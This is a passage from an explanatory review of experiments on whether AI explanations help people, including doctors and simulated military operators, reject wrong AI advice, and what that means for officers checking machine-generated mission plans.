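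The same researchers gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each, in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was again right on six. Students working alone were right 24.6% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it, but none of the extra information made a significant difference. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

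Checking a verbal description of shapes against a picture is hard, so these explanations probably saved students little effort. The explanations also came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. The two experiments differ in both the task and the quality of the explanations, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two.

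In a smaller study of 27 students, explanations acted as something like a competence cue, raising students' confidence without improving their accuracy. Students solved each puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

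### Remedies and what they cost

If people check too little, designers can try to make them think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait for the explanation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested it with an AI that advised on food. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that it reduced acceptance of wrong advice but also of right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

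In terms of the inequality, a forced wait removes much of the benefit of not checking, because someone who has to wait ten seconds anyway saves no time by not thinking.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three milder measures with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants each answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. One group saw a reminder to verify the advice. Another saw words highlighted in red where the model had been unsure which word to write. A third read the model's argument without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

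The table gives the LSAT results for cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

| | Adopted right advice (H) | Adopted wrong advice (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
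| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting uncertain words mostly made people more reluctant to take any advice. The reminder seems to have helped people tell right advice from wrong, but its advantage over ordinary advice was only just significant and would not remain so after correcting for testing three measures. The advantage also came from two questions and didn't appear with the jars. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent reminder, as Skitka's students perhaps did with the word "Verify".

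Leaving out the final answer had the clearest drawback. With the jars, people who had to finish the calculation themselves spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given ordinary advice, relative to the time they took over their first estimate. Of those who had to finish the calculation, 67% moved at all towards good advice, compared with 91% of people given ordinary advice, and 57% moved at all towards bad advice, compared with 85%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.3 for both groups, so the extra time made people more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

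**Uncertainty displays** slow people down less. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, asked 445 people to make predictions about students, borrowers and earners. People who saw how uncertain the AI was about each case were slightly more accurate than those who saw only its prediction, and took no longer. Seven of the 148 people with the display were more accurate than the AI, compared with two of the 150 without it. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display showed a single probability or a range.

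The gain was barely statistically significant, and the paper gives overall accuracy, not separate rates for right and wrong predictions. Almost everyone was less accurate than the AI, so they could have improved just by following it more. More important, the researchers used the known answers to make sure the uncertainty was well calibrated, which nobody can do for an air mission that hasn't happened yet. Without that calibration, showing uncertainty may not help. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only the answer.

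**Explanations adapted to trust** change with the person's trust in the AI rather than with the case. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people solved 30 problems with an AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. The AI gave reasons for its next answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. Among people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10 to 23% when trust was high, and the supporting reasons reduced underreliance by 13 to 31% when trust was low. Giving either kind of explanation every time worked less well.

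A forced pause of ten seconds at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, without any explanation. People who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait. The interventions could also change people's later trust, so moments of high or low trust are not quite comparable between groups.

Using this method in a headquarters would be awkward. Officers would have to rate their trust after every plan, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it accurately enough from people's behaviour. Participants also learnt the right answer after each problem, which officers would not. An aid that gives a stronger case for its advice whenever trust is low would also do so when the officer has good reason to doubt it.

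In 2023 Miller proposed a more radical remedy, in which software stops recommending and instead sets out the evidence for and against each option, leaving the choice to the person. Fok and Weld think this may help people consider the alternatives instead of fixing on one, though measures that force people to do this take more time and effort. Military staffs already compare courses of action in a similar way. But Palta and colleagues found that two-sided arguments made it harder for raters to tell right answers from wrong ones, so officers would need evidence they can check, not just more arguments.

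### When there is little time to check

Time pressure raises E. An officer with five minutes to review three plans gives up something else for every minute spent checking, and cannot finish a check that takes longer than the deadline allows. The effort account therefore predicts that people under pressure will accept more wrong recommendations, and that only explanations that are very quick to verify will still help. The competence-cue account makes a similar prediction for a different reason, which is that people in a hurry have less opportunity to look beyond their first impression.

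None of the experiments above compared people with and without a deadline. The closest evidence comes from studies of forced pauses and from Skitka's simulator. A forced pause of a few seconds can make people more careful. In the simulator, busy students followed most of the wrong directives although a glance at the gauges would have exposed them, which suggests that people who are busy with something else can skip even a quick check.

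Some of these remedies would fit into five minutes better than others. Displaying uncertainty adds almost no reading time. There is time for a ten-second pause for a single air mission plan, but not for a warning of an incoming missile. Leaving the officer to work out the final answer would defeat much of the purpose of software that plans in seconds.

An explanation could instead help the officer decide what to check. A plan may rest on a dozen assumptions when there is time for only one phone call. The best assumption to check is the one with the highest expected loss (the chance that it is false times the loss that would result) per minute of checking. If four aircraft can't get home without a tanker that was last confirmed yesterday evening, it is better to call about the tanker than about a weather forecast issued ten minutes ago. Software could rank the assumptions this way and show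 the tanker squadron's phone number beside the first, although the ranking would itself be a recommendation that could be wrong.

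## Experiments with doctors and other trained professionals

A planning officer has years of training and is accountable for the result, unlike most participants in the experiments so far. Medicine has the best evidence on whether training and accountability protect people from wrong AI advice that comes with an explanation, because researchers can give doctors real cases with known answers.

### Hospital patients and a biased model

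Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw images explaining the predictions.

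| | Accuracy | Change from working alone (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and that difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so explanations may have offset over half of the loss or none of it, but clearly not all of it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that regulatory guidance had recently called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from AI errors.

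The results also show no sign that explanations made clinicians accept more bad advice, which would have lowered accuracy with the biased model. This evidence is only indirect, because the standard model presumably made mistakes too, and the published abstract gives accuracy rather than separate acceptance rates for good and bad advice.

The explanations should have exposed the model's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they openly showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This flaw is harder to spot than the maze route that went through a wall, because a clinician has to notice that the highlighted patch is bone, remember that bone has nothing to do with pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless. Clinicians who did so had a decent alternative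 in their own judgement, which was right 73% of the time.

### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two kinds of explanation. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in training. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six of them. Half the doctors got "local" explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious part of the image. The others got "global" explanations, which showed the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

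| | Boxes (local) | Typical example (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Explanations that used boxes made doctors faster, and more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either type of explanation. The small difference between the two types could easily be due to chance, and the researchers say they may have had too few of these cases to detect an effect.

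Doctors spent less than a second longer on wrong advice than on right advice. The gap would probably be larger if wrong advice had often made them suspicious enough to check it. The researchers also measured how quickly each doctor came to agree with the AI, and they describe quick agreement as reliance without verification. Boxes made doctors agree faster whether the advice was right or wrong, although doctors rated the AI about equally useful with either explanation.

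Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than advice alone. Other studies of medical images do make that comparison, with mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays averaged 83.8% with an explained AI and 79.1% with an unexplained one. They found 90.4% of the diseased cases either way, so the benefit came from fewer false alarms about healthy lungs. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and highlighting the image added less than one further point, which was not significant.

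Some favourable results don't show how people respond when the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its experiment tested only correct advice.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested explanations more like the paragraph that the planning officer reads. They gave 20 published cases with scans to 101 US radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years in medicine. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

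Radiologists who read the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their acceptance rates don't support that conclusion very well. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

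| | GPT-4's accuracy | Right diagnoses accepted (H) | Wrong diagnoses accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Radiologists accepted right diagnoses more often with the reasoning than without it, but accepted about as many wrong ones. They accepted 94% of the right diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning. GPT-4 also got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, and that case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

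Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. When they controlled statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning group still did better. When they kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The experiment is decent evidence that a rationale need not make experts accept more errors, but only weak evidence that it helps them catch errors.

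The ranked list result is more worrying for a military staff, because planning software also ranks one course of action above others. Radiologists accepted the top diagnosis most of the time even when it was wrong, although the list showed them alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in the two formats, seven with the list and four with the reasoning, and the list's mistakes may have been more convincing.

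### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Links to sources helped the public reject a chatbot's wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a doctor reads a source and thinks it supports the AI's answer. They built CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to them. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer.

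The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The next table covers only the cases in which either the doctor or CORA, but not both, was right at first. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published counts.

| Doctor's view of the sources | Adopted right advice (H) | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
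| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The acceptance threshold was much lower when a source appeared supportive. Discrimination (d′) also looks worse, but the bottom row has only two errors, so the difference is not reliable.

Relying on the sources was reasonable. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought that a source supported the answer, compared with 66% when they did not. But this reliance is dangerous when a source seems to support a wrong answer. The doctors also relied on CORA too little when no source seemed to support its answer, adopting only a third of its right answers in those cases. The published counts imply that CORA was right about 87% of the time, so the doctors would have done better overall by always accepting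 its answer.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, and a doctor who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately. No participant saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study doesn't show what effect adding them has. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues that is consistent with the worry. In it, a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained serious mistakes.

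### How much expertise protects

The clearest estimate of how much experience helps comes from an experiment without explanations. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

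| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested them only on such cases would see little difference between them. Moderately experienced radiologists were hardly better at resisting wrong suggestions than the least experienced. Very experienced radiologists were far better at it, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

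In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in medicine, finance, national security, public administration and other fields. They found broad agreement that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. Among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds, for example, those with training in wound care accepted less wrong advice. When software misread heart tracings, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among doctors specialising in cardiology, and from about 85% to 27% among other doctors.

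Doctors with a low opinion of AI still need expertise to judge its advice. In one of the reviewed experiments, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it anyway. Doctors' confidence is also an unreliable sign of their accuracy, since the two went together among the cardiology specialists but not among the other doctors.

Reliance on AI advice varies with **AI literacy**, meaning how much someone knows about AI. Romeo and Conti report Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and people who knew a lot struck the best balance. If learning about AI causes this pattern, a two-day course could make a staff officer more prone to automation bias. But people who study AI differ from those who don't in many other ways, so the finding doesn't show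 what a course would do.

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without improving decisions or reducing automation bias. In one study of mammograms, coloured heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right and encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. Elsewhere, complicated explanations added to people's mental workload, while very simple ones made them more likely to accept bad advice.

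The review can't show how common automation bias is, because it included only experiments designed to study automation bias or overreliance. It also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations. Even so, in three of its studies people showed no general tendency to follow the AI, and instead accepted advice that matched what they already believed. An officer who already favours the northern route may accept software's advice to take it without needing to be persuaded.

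### What carries over to a military staff

Officers, like doctors, are trained professionals, so their knowledge should partly protect them from accepting wrong AI advice, mainly on subjects they know well. A logistics officer may spot an impossible refuelling plan at once but have no better idea than a layperson whether a radar site is active. Having each specialist check the part of the plan they know would use their expertise better than asking one officer to approve the whole plan.

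Accountability is a less reassuring safeguard. The doctors in these experiments accepted many of the AI's errors even though they were used to being responsible for patients, but their answers put no patient at risk. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on choosing job applicants in which telling people about the AI's possible errors made them check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. Holding pilots accountable had not helped in the cockpit simulators either. Warning users about the errors the software tends to make is probably more useful than reminding them that they will be held responsible.

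Time limits would probably make over-reliance on AI advice worse. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had no time limit. In another experiment that Romeo and Conti cite, people who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's advice followed it more closely, though less so in tasks that required spatial reasoning, which may include map reading.

Experiments with written cases may also exaggerate the problem. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether the doctors had received the chatbot's assessment. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying it. But the similarity of the notes doesn't show whether any doctor accepted a wrong assessment.

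Doctors also build their expertise under conditions that a planning staff lacks. A radiologist reads thousands of similar images and can often learn from a biopsy or a later scan what was there. An officer plans far fewer real missions, each different, and rarely gets such a clear answer. Exercises provide some of that practice, but their realism is limited by how well the people who run them can imagine the enemy. Twenty years of service may therefore protect an officer less against a bad plan than twenty years of reading mammograms protects a radiologist against a bad rating.

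Unlike a tumour, an enemy can use knowledge of what the software checks to disguise itself. If air-defence crews keep their radars switched off, the software will rate the northern route as safe. Its explanation, that the route avoids all known air defences, will be faithful to the software's reasoning and supported by the source behind it. The officer could check every word and still approve a plan that flies into an ambush. To detect the deception, the officer would need a source other than the intelligence that misled the software, or experience of how this enemy hides its radars.

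## Simulated military control tasks

Military researchers can test explanations in simulations, whose designers know which advice is wrong because they control the weather and the enemy. For over a decade, these researchers have studied whether people supervise robots and vehicles better when software shows its reasoning. Most participants have been students, but the tasks resemble mission planning much more than judging hotel reviews or reading mammograms does.

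### Three levels of transparency

Researchers in this field usually call an explanation "transparency". Many design their displays around a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory. The "agent" is software that observes its surroundings and acts or gives advice to reach a goal. Situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it, means noticing what is around you, understanding it and foreseeing what will happen next. The model has a level of transparency to support each.

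| Level | What the display shows | Invented example for an air mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is doing or proposing, and its goal | "Take the northern route and arrive at 0710" |
| 2 | Why, including the constraints it considered | "The southern route passes a known air-defence site" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Lands with 20 minutes of fuel, or less if the headwind strengthens" |

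The levels are cumulative, so an experiment typically compares level 1 alone with levels 1 and 2, and with all three. Level 1 is roughly a recommendation without an explanation.

The model lists information a display could show, but that information may not help people. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early test in which 45 students monitored a simulated robot vehicle that accompanied an infantry squad. Students who saw the robot's reasons, with or without its forecasts, answered questions about the situation no better than students who saw only its current status. Trust rose during the session only in the group that saw reasons without forecasts. The students had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

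### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the best-known results in favour of transparency. Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle through missions. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant did eight missions at each of the three transparency levels.

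As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the software more and found it easier to use. They took no longer to respond, and their workload did not rise. Earlier research had found that such benefits took more time and effort.

The software's first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because it didn't account for outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. This kind of error is realistic, like the case of the grounded tanker that is missing from the software's data. A display of what went into the software's choice gives the officer a chance to notice what is missing.

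However, the result doesn't show that people caught more errors, because the published abstract gives overall performance but not separate rates for accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones. With an aid that is right five times out of eight, performance can improve even if people accept more wrong plans, as long as that rate rises by less than 1.7 percentage points for every point that acceptance of right plans rises.

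### The RoboLeader convoys

The US Army Research Laboratory's experiments with RoboLeader, a route-planning aid, give separate figures for right and wrong advice. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two of these experiments. The first, also the subject of *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, had 60 participants from a US university. Each guided a convoy of three vehicles, one of them in the air, through a simulated city. They also answered messages from their commander and watched camera feeds for armed civilians.

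RoboLeader suggested a change of route six times in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six suggestions were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information needed to recognise the wrong ones. The researchers divided participants into three groups, each of which saw a different kind of message from RoboLeader:

- The first group read only that RoboLeader recommended a change of route.
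- The second also read the reason, such as dense fog in the area.
- The third read the reason and how long ago the report had come in, such as one hour.

The rates in the next table come from each group's average number of mistakes, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates.

| RoboLeader's message | Right suggestions accepted (H) | Wrong suggestions accepted (F) | d′ | c | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
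| No reason | 93% | 54% | 1.40 | −0.80 | 3.5 seconds |
| Reason | 91% | 19% | 2.23 | −0.24 | 2.8 seconds |
| Reason and time of report | 93% | 44% | 1.65 | −0.68 | 3.2 seconds |

Giving a reason in a few words cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by about 35 percentage points, while people still accepted nearly all the right ones. This is the clearest case so far of an explanation that informs. Each group had only about 20 people, so the true reduction could be from about 15 to 55 points, but even 15 would be useful. Decision times did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected people to take longer when they had more to think about.

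Such a short explanation may have helped so much because it showed how little information RoboLeader's recommendation was based on. A bare recommendation leaves people guessing about what information the software has. Someone who has just heard from the commander that the road is clear may still defer to RoboLeader, in case it has detected something else. Once the message gives fog as the reason, they can compare it with what the commander said and overrule the recommendation with some confidence.

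Adding the time of the report brought back most of the wrong acceptances. This is a problem for designers of planning tools, because an officer checking a tanker's status seems to need exactly that information. Wright and colleagues think the extra item created ambiguity, which encouraged people to defer. A person who reads that a report is an hour old still has to work out whether the commander's message is newer, while also watching for armed civilians. A planning tool could make that comparison and display "a later report contradicts this", although nobody tested such a message here.

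*The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior* (2017), a separate analysis of eye movements by the same researchers, concludes that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while the third group, who saw the most detail, were more likely overwhelmed than complacent. Training might persuade complacent people to check more, but overwhelmed people need a simpler display.

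The group that saw only the reason caught the most errors but gave the lowest trust and usability scores. Trust scores were highest for the version with the time of the report, and usability scores were highest for the one with no reason. Perhaps people like an aid less when it makes its mistakes obvious.

In the second experiment, participants received information about the alternative route as well as their current one. Reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted, and differences between individuals mattered more. Adding the time of the report again seemed to lower performance, and decisions became quicker. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on what other information is on the screen. An explanation could help an officer who has only the plan a lot, but may add little for one who already has the full fleet status and weather reports.

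### Picking the right vehicle

A group based mainly at the University of Western Australia has run a long series of experiments with a different task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues (2024) asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. These three criteria had different weights in each mission, and route conditions such as rain changed the scores.

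Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then learnt whether they had been right. Each student did 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how the software had weighted the criteria. For another 100 missions, they also saw which vehicle the software rated better on each criterion, and bar graphs showing how it had calculated each score.

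With the fuller display, students accepted more right recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload. Their acceptance of wrong recommendations did not change. Sensitivity (d′) rose and the response criterion (c) fell, so the explanation both helped students tell right advice from wrong and made them readier to agree. This is better than the usual result with highlighted words, where acceptance of wrong advice also rose, but the gain came entirely from students accepting right advice they would otherwise have rejected.

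The lack of improvement with wrong recommendations is surprising, because the fuller display showed signs of the software's mistakes. The rain symbol was missing from the graph if the software had overlooked the rain, and the number was wrong if it had miscalculated the rain's effect. Similar flaws, too small to affect the choice, appeared in only 10% of the right recommendations. Someone who rejected every recommendation with a flaw in its graph would have accepted 90% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones.

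In the maze experiments, people readily caught errors that an explanation made visible, probably because those errors took less work to see than a missing rain symbol. A line through a wall is visibly wrong, but noticing the missing symbol requires checking the graph against the map. Showing the software's complete working is therefore not enough if the reader has to find the gap in it. A planning tool that lists the tankers it considered would have the same weakness unless it also displayed the maintenance report next to the list.

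**Confidence labels** did not help either. About half the students saw recommendations labelled "highly confident" when they were 90% likely to be right and "somewhat confident" when they were 60% likely. The two labels were equally common, so about four in five wrong recommendations were labelled "somewhat confident". Students accepted fewer recommendations with that label, whether right or wrong, and took longer over them. But they were no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and overall they did no better than students who saw no labels. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a warning of low confidence would make people study the graphs more closely, but found no sign that it did.

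Pilots gained more from a similar display in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well just by rejecting low-confidence advice.

### When the aid is reliable, or time is short

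The results of other experiments with uncrewed vehicles have ranged from clear benefits to harm. Mercado's experiment and one on defending a base, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), are among those that found benefits. According to the 2024 paper's summary of this work, telling people about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, could lead them to accept more right advice. But Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency made people accept more wrong advice and lowered their d′.

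*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant of these experiments for the planning officer. The researchers told participants before each block of missions how reliable the software would be. A fuller display helped people accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice when reliability was low. People accepted more wrong advice when reliability was high, and the fuller display did not correct this. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people did not look at the display closely enough when they expected the advice to be right. An officer who knows that 97% of the software's plans are viable has even less reason than these participants to look closely.

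Designers might instead let people choose when to open the explanation, since someone who asks for information may read it more carefully. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in two experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In the first, the aid was right 80% of the time. Participants chose the fuller display in 41% of missions, and more often when the mission seemed difficult. This did not improve their accuracy. They also did not open it more often in missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

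The 2025 experiments also failed to replicate the group's main finding. The fuller display made people faster but no more accurate, even when everyone had to see it. The first experiment had 73 participants, enough for a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the group had found before. One possible reason for the different result is that missions with the two displays came in random order, so habits learnt with one may have carried over to the other. Each mission also began with six seconds to look over the problem, which may have helped people with both displays.

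When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled all their work with this task, the fuller display improved accuracy, reduced decision time and workload, and increased trust. Reviews and meta-analyses of transparency in other tasks, which the 2024 paper cites, also associate it with more accurate use of automation, without added time or workload. Most of the studies that tested experts in more realistic settings, including ship navigation, nuclear power plants and soldiers' manoeuvres, had similar results. This is fairly good evidence that people perform better with these displays, but weaker evidence that they catch errors, because the Australian group's own experiments show that accuracy can rise even when people accept wrong advice just as often.

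Transparency also seems to offer little protection under pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in earlier experiments it did not make up for the accuracy people lost when they had very little time or a second task. An officer with five minutes for three plans is likely to have both problems.

### Why these results are kinder to explanations

Explanations often helped people tell good advice from bad in these simulations, though they rarely did in the online experiments. Much of the difference comes from how researchers build the simulations.

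The explanations in these tasks make claims that people can check. They can use a commander's message or a map to find out whether there is fog on the route, but they have no similar way to check a highlighted word in a hotel review. Being able to check an explanation seems to matter more than how detailed it is, since RoboLeader's few words did more to expose errors than the Australian group's three graphs.

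The displays also have a fixed structure. The fuel graph is in the same place in every mission, so people learn where to look and what a sound recommendation looks like. A language model can put the fuel figure in the first sentence of one plan's rationale and leave it out of the next, and a reader may not notice that it is missing. A planning tool could avoid this by filling in a standard table and using prose only for what doesn't fit.

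Participants also had much more practice than many people in online studies, who began after a short set of instructions. RoboLeader's users trained for an hour and a half, and the researchers dismissed anyone who scored below 90% on the tests that followed. The Australian students watched a 20-minute presentation and did 20 missions without the software before they saw any advice, so they knew how to work out the answer themselves.

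Another reason is that some of these explanations do part of the task. The Australian software's graphs had already added the effects of rain and terrain to each score, which saved people from doing the sums. This is probably why they were faster and accepted more right advice. But someone who relies on the software's sums has no independent total to compare them with, so the graphs do little to expose a mistake.

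As in the online experiments, though, the aids were often wrong (about 20% to 38% of the time), so people had more reason to check them than they would with very reliable software.

### Trust in a simulated triage

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of medical triage in DARPA's In the Moment programme, had few of these advantages. Its 263 participants were civilians recruited online, none with medical training. They decided whom to treat first in four written scenarios, then read what a fictitious decision-maker had chosen in similar scenarios and rated how much they trusted it. One group could click a button to see the decision-maker's explanations, another saw them by default, and a third got none.

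People trusted the decision-maker more when it had made the same choice as they had. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great, a statistically significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. Showing them by default instead of behind a button made practically no difference. Without explanations, the odds were 0.64 times those with the button, but this difference could be due to chance.

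Smith and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the decision-maker, although their estimates suggest a larger effect on people who disagreed. Compared with having the button, getting no explanation multiplied the odds of higher trust by about 0.64 when people disagreed with the choice and by about 0.90 when they agreed. That difference is not significant either, so the study doesn't show which group explanations affect more.

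This study can't show whether explanations cause overreliance, because the scenarios had no right answer and participants did not accept or reject advice. But its main result fits the experiments in which people accepted advice that matched what they already believed.

### Nobody has yet run the experiment on courses of action

No published experiment appears to have asked officers to judge machine-generated courses of action, some with planted errors, both with and without explanations. The Air Force's trials compared plans written by software with plans written by people. RoboLeader's suggestions concerned a single route, and Mercado's participants chose between two plans for a handful of vehicles. These last two tasks cover only parts of a course of action and leave out the enemy reactions, supply problems and competing priorities that make a whole one hard to judge.

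Such an experiment needs many officers because errors have to be rare to be realistic. To have an 80% chance of detecting whether an explanation cuts acceptance of wrong plans from 40% to 30%, researchers need about 350 judgements of wrong plans from officers who see the explanation and as many from officers who don't. If 3% of the plans are wrong and each officer reviews 20, each group needs nearly 600 officers. Planting five errors in every 20 plans reduces that to about 70 per group, but the officers then see errors often enough to stay wary.

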